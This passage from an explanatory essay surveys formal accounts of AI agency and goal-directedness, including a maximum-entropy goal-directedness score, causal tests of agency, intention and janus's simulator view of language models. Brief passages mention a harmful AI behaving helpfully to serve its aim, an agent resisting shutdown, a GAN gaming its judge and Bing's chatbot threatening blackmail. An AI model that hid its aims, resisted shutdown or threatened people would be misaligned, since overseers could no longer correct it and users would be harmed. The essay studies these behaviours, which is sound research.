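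Widening the class of devices has the opposite effect. If the class includes every possible computer program, it includes one that searches for the quickest way to a balloon, since that program is also a rule from inputs to outputs. The device description then needs only an added planner to do as well as the agent description, so the agent description's advantage can't exceed a fixed limit, however long the behaviour continues. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time the agent description spends planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call their definition of agency relative because an observer with a fast computer and an observer with a slow one could reasonably set these penalties differently and disagree about the same system.

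Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead examine whether an observer can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. The observer proposes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem where some facts are hidden and the system receives only clues about them. The observer also proposes a translation from each internal state to a set of probabilities for the hidden facts. After every clue, the system's new state must translate into exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, and its action must be the best one given those probabilities. In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden fact is true. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. This tests consistency rather than prediction.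 The machine never receives the rewards that define its supposed goal, and its beliefs may be wrong about its real surroundings. The test excludes anything that updates its beliefs only approximately, which probably includes every animal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between "agent" and "device" with a score. Their rival description is pure chance. The hard part is to state what behaviour a goal predicts, since an agent may be good or bad at reaching it. For every level of success that is possible, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. "Entropy" is a measure of this randomness, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does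 and subtract the result for random guessing:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here *U* is the utility function that represents the goal, π is the system's actual policy, and Π<sub>*U*</sub> is the set of policies that are as random as possible for their level of success. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the system has observed when it makes the decision, and |*D*| is the number of options. 𝔼<sub>π</sub> is an average over the system's actual behaviour.

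Take a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. It sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For a single decision like this, every policy in the set has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

where *s* is the position of the cheese, *d* is the move, and β sets how strongly the policy favours the better move. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably.

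Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives the same probability. The expected log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its expected log-probability is 0 and its score is 0.69.

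| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

So a mouse that succeeds four times in five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum score. The score rises slowly at first because modest success is weak evidence that the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour.

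MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure has three properties. First, the score doesn't change if every utility is multiplied by the same nonzero number or has the same constant added to it. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more goal-directed when the cheese was worth 2 than when it was worth 1. Second, the score ranges from zero, which a random policy gets, to the sum of log |*D*| over all the decisions, which a policy gets if it is the only optimal one. A longer task allows a higher score because it offers more opportunities to collect evidence. Third, the score is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect.

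In the bottom row of the table, a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that perfect failure is no more likely to be an accident than perfect success. They also offer a version that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. Neither version can distinguish a mouse that dislikes cheese from one that wants it but has a reversed sense of direction, since both run the wrong way every time. The difference lies in what the mice believe, and the formula includes what a mouse observes but not how it interprets those observations.

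Often the goal is unknown. The researcher then chooses a target, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and takes the highest score over all utility functions defined on that target. For the mouse, there are effectively three such functions: it prefers cheese, it prefers no cheese, or it doesn't care.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where wind can blow the player towards a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as the player was made to choose badly more often. The researchers then let the player play perfectly but widened its goal from one square to four. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the player was aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, and "reach those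 squares" predicted its path better than the stated goal did. With a single goal square, the best-fitting goal scored only 34.3, although a search that properly considered every goal should have scored at least the stated goal's 37.8. The search can settle on a goal that is not the best, so its result is only a lower bound.

### A weather forecaster

MacDermott and colleagues' formula applies directly to the following example, which is not from their paper. Every evening a forecaster reads a barometer, which shows low or high pressure equally often, and announces "rain" or "dry". After low pressure it rains nine times in ten, and after high pressure it stays dry nine times in ten. She always announces the more likely outcome.

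Her score for the goal of dry weather is zero. Tomorrow will be dry half the time whatever she announces, so every policy succeeds equally often, and the most random of them is to toss a coin. The best prediction of her announcements from this goal is therefore no better than chance. Her announcements match the weather 90% of the time, but that doesn't raise her score, because the measure depends only on what they cause.

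Her announcement can't change the weather, but it does affect whether her forecast is accurate. For the goal of accuracy, she scores 0.69, the maximum, because no other rule is as accurate as hers, even though one forecast in ten is wrong. If she went against the barometer on one evening in five, she would score 0.19, the same as the mouse. A forecaster of bank runs could influence the event itself if depositors read her forecast and rushed to withdraw their money, so her score for goals about banks isn't guaranteed to be zero.

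A barometer with "rain" and "dry" printed on its dial would also score 0.69 for accuracy, and a reliable thermostat would score the same for keeping the right temperature. Maximum entropy goal-directedness compares the goal with chance, and anything that reliably produces the right output beats chance by the maximum margin. Orseau and colleagues would instead compare the goal with a rule such as "when the pressure is low, point to rain", which predicts the needle just as well. A high score therefore shows that behaviour tends towards an outcome more than chance would explain, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation than a goal.

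None of these measures refers to consciousness. Orseau's test and the goal-directedness score use only the probabilities of inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo also use internal states, but consider only how those states change. If a person and a machine without any experience behaved identically in every situation, the two behavioural tests would give them the same result. Someone who believes that agency requires consciousness can accept all the results and still deny that they measure agency.

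The measures also don't determine which system is the agent. Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody has already identified the system, and the goal-directedness score applies to whichever variable the researcher labels as the decision. In Dennett's example of a chess player made of cells in the Game of Life, a researcher could label the player's moves as the decisions and winning as the target. A high score would then be evidence about the player, not about the program that updates the grid. For a language model, MacDermott and colleagues warn against using the text itself as the target, because with enough utility functions to choose from, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions. The score is informative only if the target is outside the text, such as whether a reader buys something.

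### Missing cheese, two mice and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are meant to show that the formula fails. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. They conclude that the definition makes anything goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

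The third property resolves this, since the score in such a grid is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero but reply that it is also the highest score available there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. They are equal, but at the score of a random policy, which hardly counts as attributing a goal to them. The same reasoning applies to their mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. Its moves affect its path, but every policy is equally successful, so the formula again gives zero.

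Something that has a goal can still score zero. The person hunting for the burned passport scores zero for the goal of finding it, because nothing she does can affect whether it turns up. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent. The remedy is to observe her on other days, when the thing she is looking for exists.

Rajcic and Søgaard's stone is harder to deal with than they suggest. A stone cannot move, so it has only one option and scores zero. But if a researcher mistakenly lists left, right and stay as its options, the stone always stays and never gets the cheese. Under the formula, it then counts as avoiding cheese and scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Whether the stone counts as having a goal therefore depends on whether the researcher lists moves it cannot make. One way to prevent this is to find out first what a system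 can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could manage, as Everitt and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025.

Another objection is that the same behaviour can fit many descriptions of a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. Further trials can separate many of these. If somebody replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse still runs to it, the goal was not cheese in particular. But there are always more descriptions than trials. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that makes the problem worse. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week, so something it pursues only as a means can look like its end.

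This objection matters in practice because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an AI system with a harmful aim may still behave helpfully when doing so serves that aim. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a good aim as systems become more capable. Still, the objection is mainly about which goal a system has. We can be unsure whether a man walking to the shop wants milk, breakfast or a chat with the shopkeeper and still know that he has a goal.

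Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. The mice move at the same time, and each can see the other's move. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on how the other decides, and one may bluff by heading away from the cheese. These dependencies form a cycle, which the causal models behind the score do not allow. Game theorists' methods for solving such problems become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

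Part of this difficulty comes from asking what perfectly rational mice would do. To score one mouse, a researcher only needs to know how the other mouse actually responds, and can treat it as part of the surroundings. Two moves made at the same instant cannot both be responses to each other, so dividing time into smaller steps removes the circularity. The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle, and MacDermott and colleagues say it may be unmanageable in complicated settings. Their experiments, like those of Orseau and colleagues, used small grids.

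Looking for goals inside a system could avoid some of these problems. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal may take a different form in every network. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a second program to predict the task from the networks' weights (their adjustable numbers). It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about networks that act, because the test used weights rather than activity, and a network that sorts points into two groups does not pursue anything over time.

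Rajcic and Søgaard therefore conclude that a score describes only the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Two researchers who agree on the options, the target and the possible goals will calculate the same score, just as two people who measure a car's speed from the same place will get the same answer. Physicists know exactly how to convert a speed measured from the pavement into one measured from another car, but nobody has a comparable rule for scores that start from different models. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases.

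The score also covers only the situations in which somebody has observed the system. If a lamp always hangs above the cheese, a mouse that follows light and a mouse that wants cheese get the same score, and further observation won't distinguish them until somebody moves the lamp.

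## Testing agency by changing what actions lead to

If somebody moves the lamp so that running towards the light no longer leads to cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will eventually stop following the light, while a mouse that merely follows light will continue. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

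They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plumber's plug would, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so the result alone doesn't show that the rock has the goal of stopping the water. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had come to care more about low prices.

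The firm has to find out about the change, because even a clear case of an agent can't adapt to a change it can't detect. Someone who doesn't know that a plumber has swapped the hot and cold taps will turn the wrong one at least once. The test therefore has to give the system a fair chance to learn of the change, either through repeated trials or by telling it. The system doesn't have to be conscious of the change, since the information only has to reach it in a form that could alter what it does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its own definition on this one and calls the result "functional agency", to distinguish it from anything that involves phenomenal consciousness.

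### A mouse on slippery ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or slide to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left. Its chance of success is

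$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

If it sets off left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. An experimenter can change the ice, where the cheese usually is, or both.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
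| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that knows this chooses left instead of right. It also chooses left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice has become so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. If both change at once, it chooses right as before, and an experimenter who tried only that combination might conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt. A change can also be too small to affect the mouse's choice. If the chance of finding the cheese on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right still succeeds 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. One failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence that something is not an agent.

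### How the algorithm finds decisions and goals

In the example, we already know that the mouse makes the decision and that cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues want to discover both from experiments. They use three ordinary variables: which way the mouse sets off, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a "mechanism variable", which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's direction is its policy, for its position the slipperiness of the ice, and for getting cheese where the cheese tends to be.

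In practice, the difference between the two kinds of variable often depends on timing. If the experimenter interferes on a single trial after the mouse has settled on a policy, she changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't take the change into account. The mouse can learn about the change if she makes it on every trial, and in that case she is changing a mechanism.

The algorithm begins by changing one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and recording what responds. The mouse's policy responds to changes in how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is. The ice's slipperiness doesn't respond to changes in any other mechanism, including the mouse's policy.

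To find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter then gives it cheese on a random half of the trials, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so that is the candidate for the goal.

As a last check, she makes the mouse slide at random whichever way it sets off, so its direction no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If its policy still responds to where the cheese is, it isn't responding in order to get the cheese. If the response stops, the algorithm labels the mouse's direction a decision and getting the cheese its goal.

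This test improves on the previous section's goal-directedness score, which can rate a means as highly as the end it serves. Cutting the link between them shows which is which, but only for the variables in the model. If the experimenter added the mouse's hunger to the model and relieved it in some other way, the cheese might also turn out to be a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer if the experimenter can set the mechanisms freely, and if the agents respond in the best possible way to every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. Real mice are not that reliable. The algorithm also goes wrong when two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot both serve the person's preferences, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

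A reader commenting on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that researchers often can't intervene on a mechanism. If they can only infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, the mechanism is partly their own invention. The reader added that people can change their whole policy after one event, so the distinction based on timing is less clear for them than for the mouse. Both objections are fair, and they limit the algorithm mainly to systems that researchers can rerun and alter, such as software. They don't count against the definition, because a system may be disposed to adapt even if nobody can test it.

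### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat does not adapt when someone replaces the boiler with a cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts, and so is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. When training ends, developers usually stop adjusting the network's parameters, so its policy is frozen. If somebody then reverses the controls of the game it learned to play, the policy will generally press the same buttons as before, but if the developers retrain it with the reversed controls, it will learn to press different ones. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. They suggest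 that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

It is odd to count a thermostat and its designers as one agent when the designers may have retired years ago. The reader who commented on the summary similarly complained that most people think of agents as physical things. Counting them together also risks including too much. A rock that a plumber picked to fit a pipe would be part of an agent too, since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The wider verdict is best understood as an explanation of where the adaptation comes from, and it doesn't make the thermostat itself any better at dealing with the cooling unit.

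The robot arm from the first section would fail this test even though it plans, a result Kenton and colleagues do not discuss. The arm compares movements by their predicted results, but the network that makes the predictions has finished its training. If somebody reversed the motors, the arm would move away from the goal, take a new picture, and make the same mistake again. A rat that learned from its failures would pass without comparing any predictions. So planning alone does not make a system an agent in this sense, because its predictions must also change when the world does.

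Some of the same researchers later moved away from a yes-or-no answer. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree that depends on how quickly and how well a system adapts and how many kinds of change it can handle. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. This approach doesn't automatically exclude a frozen policy, and they list policies trained by reinforcement learning among their examples of agents.

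### A driver who reverses every instruction

Neither group applies the test in detail to a route planner, but doing so is easy. Suppose a driver turns right whenever her phone says left, and left whenever it says right. To get her to the station, the phone would have to give the opposite of each correct instruction. An ordinary phone instead detects that the car is off the route, calculates a new one, and gives another correct instruction, which she also reverses. The phone adapts to where the car is, but not to what its instructions cause the driver to do.

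If the phone receives traffic reports, it displays a different route when a road closes. This looks like adaptation to a change in what the old route leads to, but the phone fails the algorithm's last check. If the driver put it in the glove compartment and went wherever she liked, its display would have no effect on the car, yet the display would still change whenever a traffic report came in. The display therefore does not count as a decision aimed at getting the car to the station. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that Google Maps is not trying to achieve anything.

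A different app could pass if it recorded which way each driver turned after each instruction and chose the instruction that had worked best. It would learn to say "left" to this driver when the station was on the right. It would not need motors or a better map to do this.

### A language model told that consequences have changed

Suppose a language model is playing a text adventure and has to reach a tower to the north. According to a sentence in its prompt, a spell has reversed the compass, so typing "north" now moves the player south. A capable model will typically type "south", even though its parameters are as frozen as those of the game-playing network.

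Whether its policy has changed depends on what we call its policy. The rule that takes any text and assigns probabilities to the next token is the same as before, but the rule that takes a position in the game and gives a command is different, because "south" has replaced "north". The second description seems fairer. We could also describe a person as having one fixed rule that determines her next action from everything that has ever happened to her, and nobody would conclude that people never adapt. Miehling and colleagues likewise credit language models with "contextual" adaptation, which adjusts behaviour without changing the parameters, and credit thermostats with none.

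A system can change its command after reading about the consequences without choosing the command for the sake of those consequences. The algorithm's last check would also help distinguish the two. The prompt could say that the player is tied to a cart, so that no command has any effect, and the experimenter could then move the tower from north to south. A system that types commands in order to reach the tower would have no reason to respond to this move, but a model that has only learned that players in stories head for towers might type the new direction anyway. The experimenter could also reverse the commands without mentioning it, to test whether the model can work out the change from its failed moves or has to be told.

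Even if the model passed, the test would not show that the simulator itself was the agent. If the text described a player who had not heard about the spell, a base model might well continue it with "north", because that is what such a player would type. The player's choice of command is what adapts in this example. MacDermott and colleagues' list of agents accordingly includes the characters that language models simulate.

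### Intended effects and side effects

Experiments of this kind can also separate what an agent intends from what it merely brings about. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent doing *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent, provided that *a′* were guaranteed to cause *o* as well. In simplified form, the condition is

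$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',\,o\ \text{guaranteed}]$$

where *U* is the agent's utility and 𝔼 is the average the agent expects.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £100,000 and the garage is worth £40,000, so he gains £60,000 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would gain more by leaving the garage alone (£100,000) than by burning it. He would no longer want to burn it, so he intended to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, and he would still want to burn it. This means he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

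The full definition also covers actions taken for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make the other action just as good. If the set could be larger, "Bob gets the money and Alice loses her car" would also pass the test, and the loss of the car would wrongly count as intended.

Ward and colleagues' definition gives the result Bratman wanted for his two bombers. If the children were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would have no reason to drop his bombs, while the other bomber would still want to destroy the factory. But Ward and colleagues define the intention with which someone acts, which is different from an intention in Bratman's sense and in the sense used so far. They argue that their definition covers commitment because it applies to a whole policy, including future decisions. However, a policy may be to reconsider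 everything at each step. The slippery-ice mouse intends to get the cheese on their definition, even if nothing about it resembles the woman's decision on Monday to visit her sister on Friday.

Outside observers seldom know a system's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intention. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by asking whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It said the person should call for help and not treat themselves. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the person medical help.

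In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The only way to guarantee an outcome in a prompt is to add words, and those words may change the answer for some other reason. The same doubt applies to the sentence about the spell.

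### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables a researcher includes. Their example has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the researcher leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the researcher instead leaves out whether the readings are correct.

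The number of agents found can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If the model includes the estimates, the algorithm finds two agents, a critic that aims at accuracy and an actor that aims at a high estimate. In a coarser model of the same system, it finds only one.

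In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency in general. They start from four properties, largely from the biological account of minimal agency, and argue that deciding whether a system has any of them first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

| Property | What somebody has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being an individual | Where the system ends | A stick may be part of the person who feels the way with it, or an object that the person holds |
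| Being the source of its actions | Which causes to include | The thermometer counts as a decision only if the blueprint is left out |
| Having a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of calling for 20 degrees |
| Adapting | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself stays the same |

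They call these choices a reference frame and conclude that agency is always relative to one. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation, as in Dennett's intentional stance, might be a principle for choosing one. Their argument is informal, and they leave a proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

Something can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once somebody has chosen the seat or the track, the answer is fixed. The choice of boundary and variables works in much the same way. Two researchers who include the same variables and run the same experiments will reach the same verdict about the thermometer. But while physicists can convert velocities in either direction, a researcher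 can work out what the smaller models would show from the full model and not the reverse, because a model without the blueprint has lost information.

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, show how definite the answers can be once somebody has drawn a boundary. They evolved simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks, and measured how much each movement was caused by a creature's internal parts and how much by its sensors. Successful creatures with one sensor relied more on their internal parts than creatures with two.

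The other two choices are more about what "agent" means than about where to measure from. Two people can agree on the boundary, the variables and the result of every experiment, and still disagree about whether the broken thermostat has a goal, because they disagree about what should count as one. Similarly, people may disagree about how tall someone must be to count as tall, but the person's height doesn't depend on who measures it. Abel and colleagues' argument therefore shows partly that agency is relative and partly that the word is vague. Kenton and colleagues' definition removes some of the vagueness. By their test, a thermostat that calls for 20 degrees whatever happens has no goal, because it doesn't adapt to anything.

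Whether the route planner counts as an agent still depends on what the model includes. When the model included the car and driver, the phone's display was not a decision. A programmer might instead include only the route that the search selects and the total time that the program computes for it. If someone edits the stored travel times, the search selects a different route, so in this smaller model the selected route is a decision, and its goal is a low total time. The search is therefore an agent with respect to a number in the phone's memory but not with respect to the car, and these two conclusions are consistent.

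Consciousness does not seem to depend on the choice of frame. Whether a bat feels pain surely doesn't depend on which variables a zoologist uses to describe it. If so, anyone who thinks agency requires consciousness needs a condition that holds regardless of frame, and the adaptation test cannot provide one.

The question being asked about agency often determines whether to test only the finished system or include the process that produced it. A householder who wants to know whether an existing thermostat will work with a new boiler can ignore the thermostat's designers, but someone asking why nearly every thermostat in a shop suits the heaters people own has to include them. Similarly, an engineer should test the frozen network to learn how it will behave if its controls change tomorrow, and test the training process to learn what another month of training might produce.

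## Whether a text predictor has goals of its own

A base model can type commands for the player in the text adventure, who wants to reach the tower. It would just as readily write the part of a guard who wants to keep the player out. In 2022, a writer using the pseudonym janus argued from this flexibility that characters like the player and the guard have goals, but the model that writes them does not.

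### The argument of *Simulators*

janus's essay *Simulators* deals with base models, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training adjusts a base model only so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.
2. The model's own words play no part in training, so nothing scores them by what they bring about, and training gives the model no reason to prefer one outcome to another.
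3. The finished model continues whatever the text sets up. It will write for a character with the opposite aim, ruin a character's plans for the sake of the story, or end the scene and the character with it.
4. Something with a goal of its own would favour that goal whichever character it was writing.

The goals in the text therefore belong to the characters, not the model. This conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which janus doesn't state.

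A network may not end up doing what its training rewards. janus therefore assumes that training has worked, so that the network does what the prediction target rewards and pursues nothing else. The model can write for any side, which is some evidence for this assumption, but a novelist with a cause can also write convincing opponents. janus would answer that such a novelist is one more simulated character. If the prompt reads like that novelist's work, the model keeps arguing for the cause, and if the prompt changes, the model simulates a different author.

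janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine everything a hungry fox does, but they do not want the rabbit, and they determine just as exactly how the rabbit escapes. If one student passes an exam and another fails it, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have only half learned the subject. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer from a language model shows what one simulated answerer knows, and another prompt may produce an answerer who gets it right.

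The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Physical laws are short, and everything particular to the fox is in the arrangement of its matter. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life is similar, since the rule fits in a sentence and the pattern of cells contains the whole player. In a language model it is nearly the reverse. The text may describe the guard only as suspicious, while the network's billions of parameters supply what suspicious guards know and do. janus grants that physics and language models differ in how much is contained in the rule and how much in what it acts on. So if the guard is an agent, most of what makes him one is in the network, even though the network does not share his goals.

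*Simulators* also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. janus derives this from two assumptions, that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal and that agents are in principle predictable. A better predictor therefore need not produce better agents. If the text so far shows a careless chess player, a more accurate model will imitate that player's mistakes more convincingly. Much of the text that a model learns from, such as the year in a date, isn't anyone's attempt to achieve a goal. But the thesis is about what a predictor can simulate, and it does not show that the predictor has no goals of its own.

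### An agent that wants to play roles

According to janus, Gwern once remarked that people who use GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, for long enough begin to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus finds this as unnatural as treating physics as an agent that cares only about applying its own laws correctly. It adds a player behind the roles, and janus sees no evidence of one. It also suggests false predictions. An agent that valued predicting text correctly should, given the opportunity:

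- steer towards text that is easier to predict;
- improve its own ability to predict;
- stop people from shutting it down, since it could then predict nothing.

janus would expect none of this from a base model, because training never rewarded it for influencing what it would have to predict.

Some systems trained in other ways do something like the first of these. A generative adversarial network pairs a network that makes pictures with another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. janus mentions one that draws cartoon characters and always poses them with their hands hidden. Hands are hard to draw, and training judged this network only on the pictures it produced, so leaving hands out improved its results. A base model can't improve its results this way because its training text is fixed in advance.

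Someone who defends the role-playing agent hypothesis could say that the agent has a narrower desire. If it wants only to give the best probabilities for the current token, it has no reason to make later text easier to predict or to avoid being shut down afterwards. But it would then behave exactly like a simulator with no desires. Such a model could score high on goal-directedness toward accuracy, but so could a barometer. Calling accuracy the model's goal is harmless, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

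Training also takes later tokens into account. When the network predicts the fiftieth token, it uses results it stored while processing the tenth, so training adjusts how it processes the tenth partly to improve that later prediction. Readers of *Simulators* have argued over how much this matters. Training rewards the network for computing results that help with later predictions, but not for steering the text.

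### Role play and twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a hidden script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives a sample of its conversation, which the model continues in the same style. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a user with blackmail and told another that it loved him. Shanahan and his co-authors attribute these replies to the many rejected lovers and rogue computers in the training text, and deny that they revealed a true self behind the friendly one.

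They compare a chatbot to improvised theatre because it does not settle on a character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot of this kind gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. Suppose it has said that the object is alive, smaller than a person and often kept in houses. When the player gives up, it says it was thinking of a cat. If the player regenerates that reply, it may say a goldfish.

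A person who had picked a cat as the object to be guessed would have a settled state that guided her answers, which is part of what Bratman means by an intention. The chatbot gives consistent answers without such a state. But Shanahan and colleagues point out that a hidden note naming the object would fix this, so the lack of commitment comes from the set-up rather than from language models as such.

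They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". A chatbot acts, but not on its own behalf, although a character can play the part of someone who does. They can still distinguish a character's mistakes from its lies. If a model's training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and it plays a truthful assistant, it will name France as champions however often the user regenerates the answer. If it is making up an answer, the answer will vary. A character who plays a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent, but he will mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows, so someone who plays both buyers can detect the deception.

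The paper is not independent support for *Simulators*, since janus has described it as presenting the same ideas again. It also deals mainly with base models. Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between simulator and character may begin to break down after reinforcement learning, and that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot". The difference is surely moot to a person who has lost money to a character, but the loss doesn't settle who intended it.

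### Prediction, imitation and simulation

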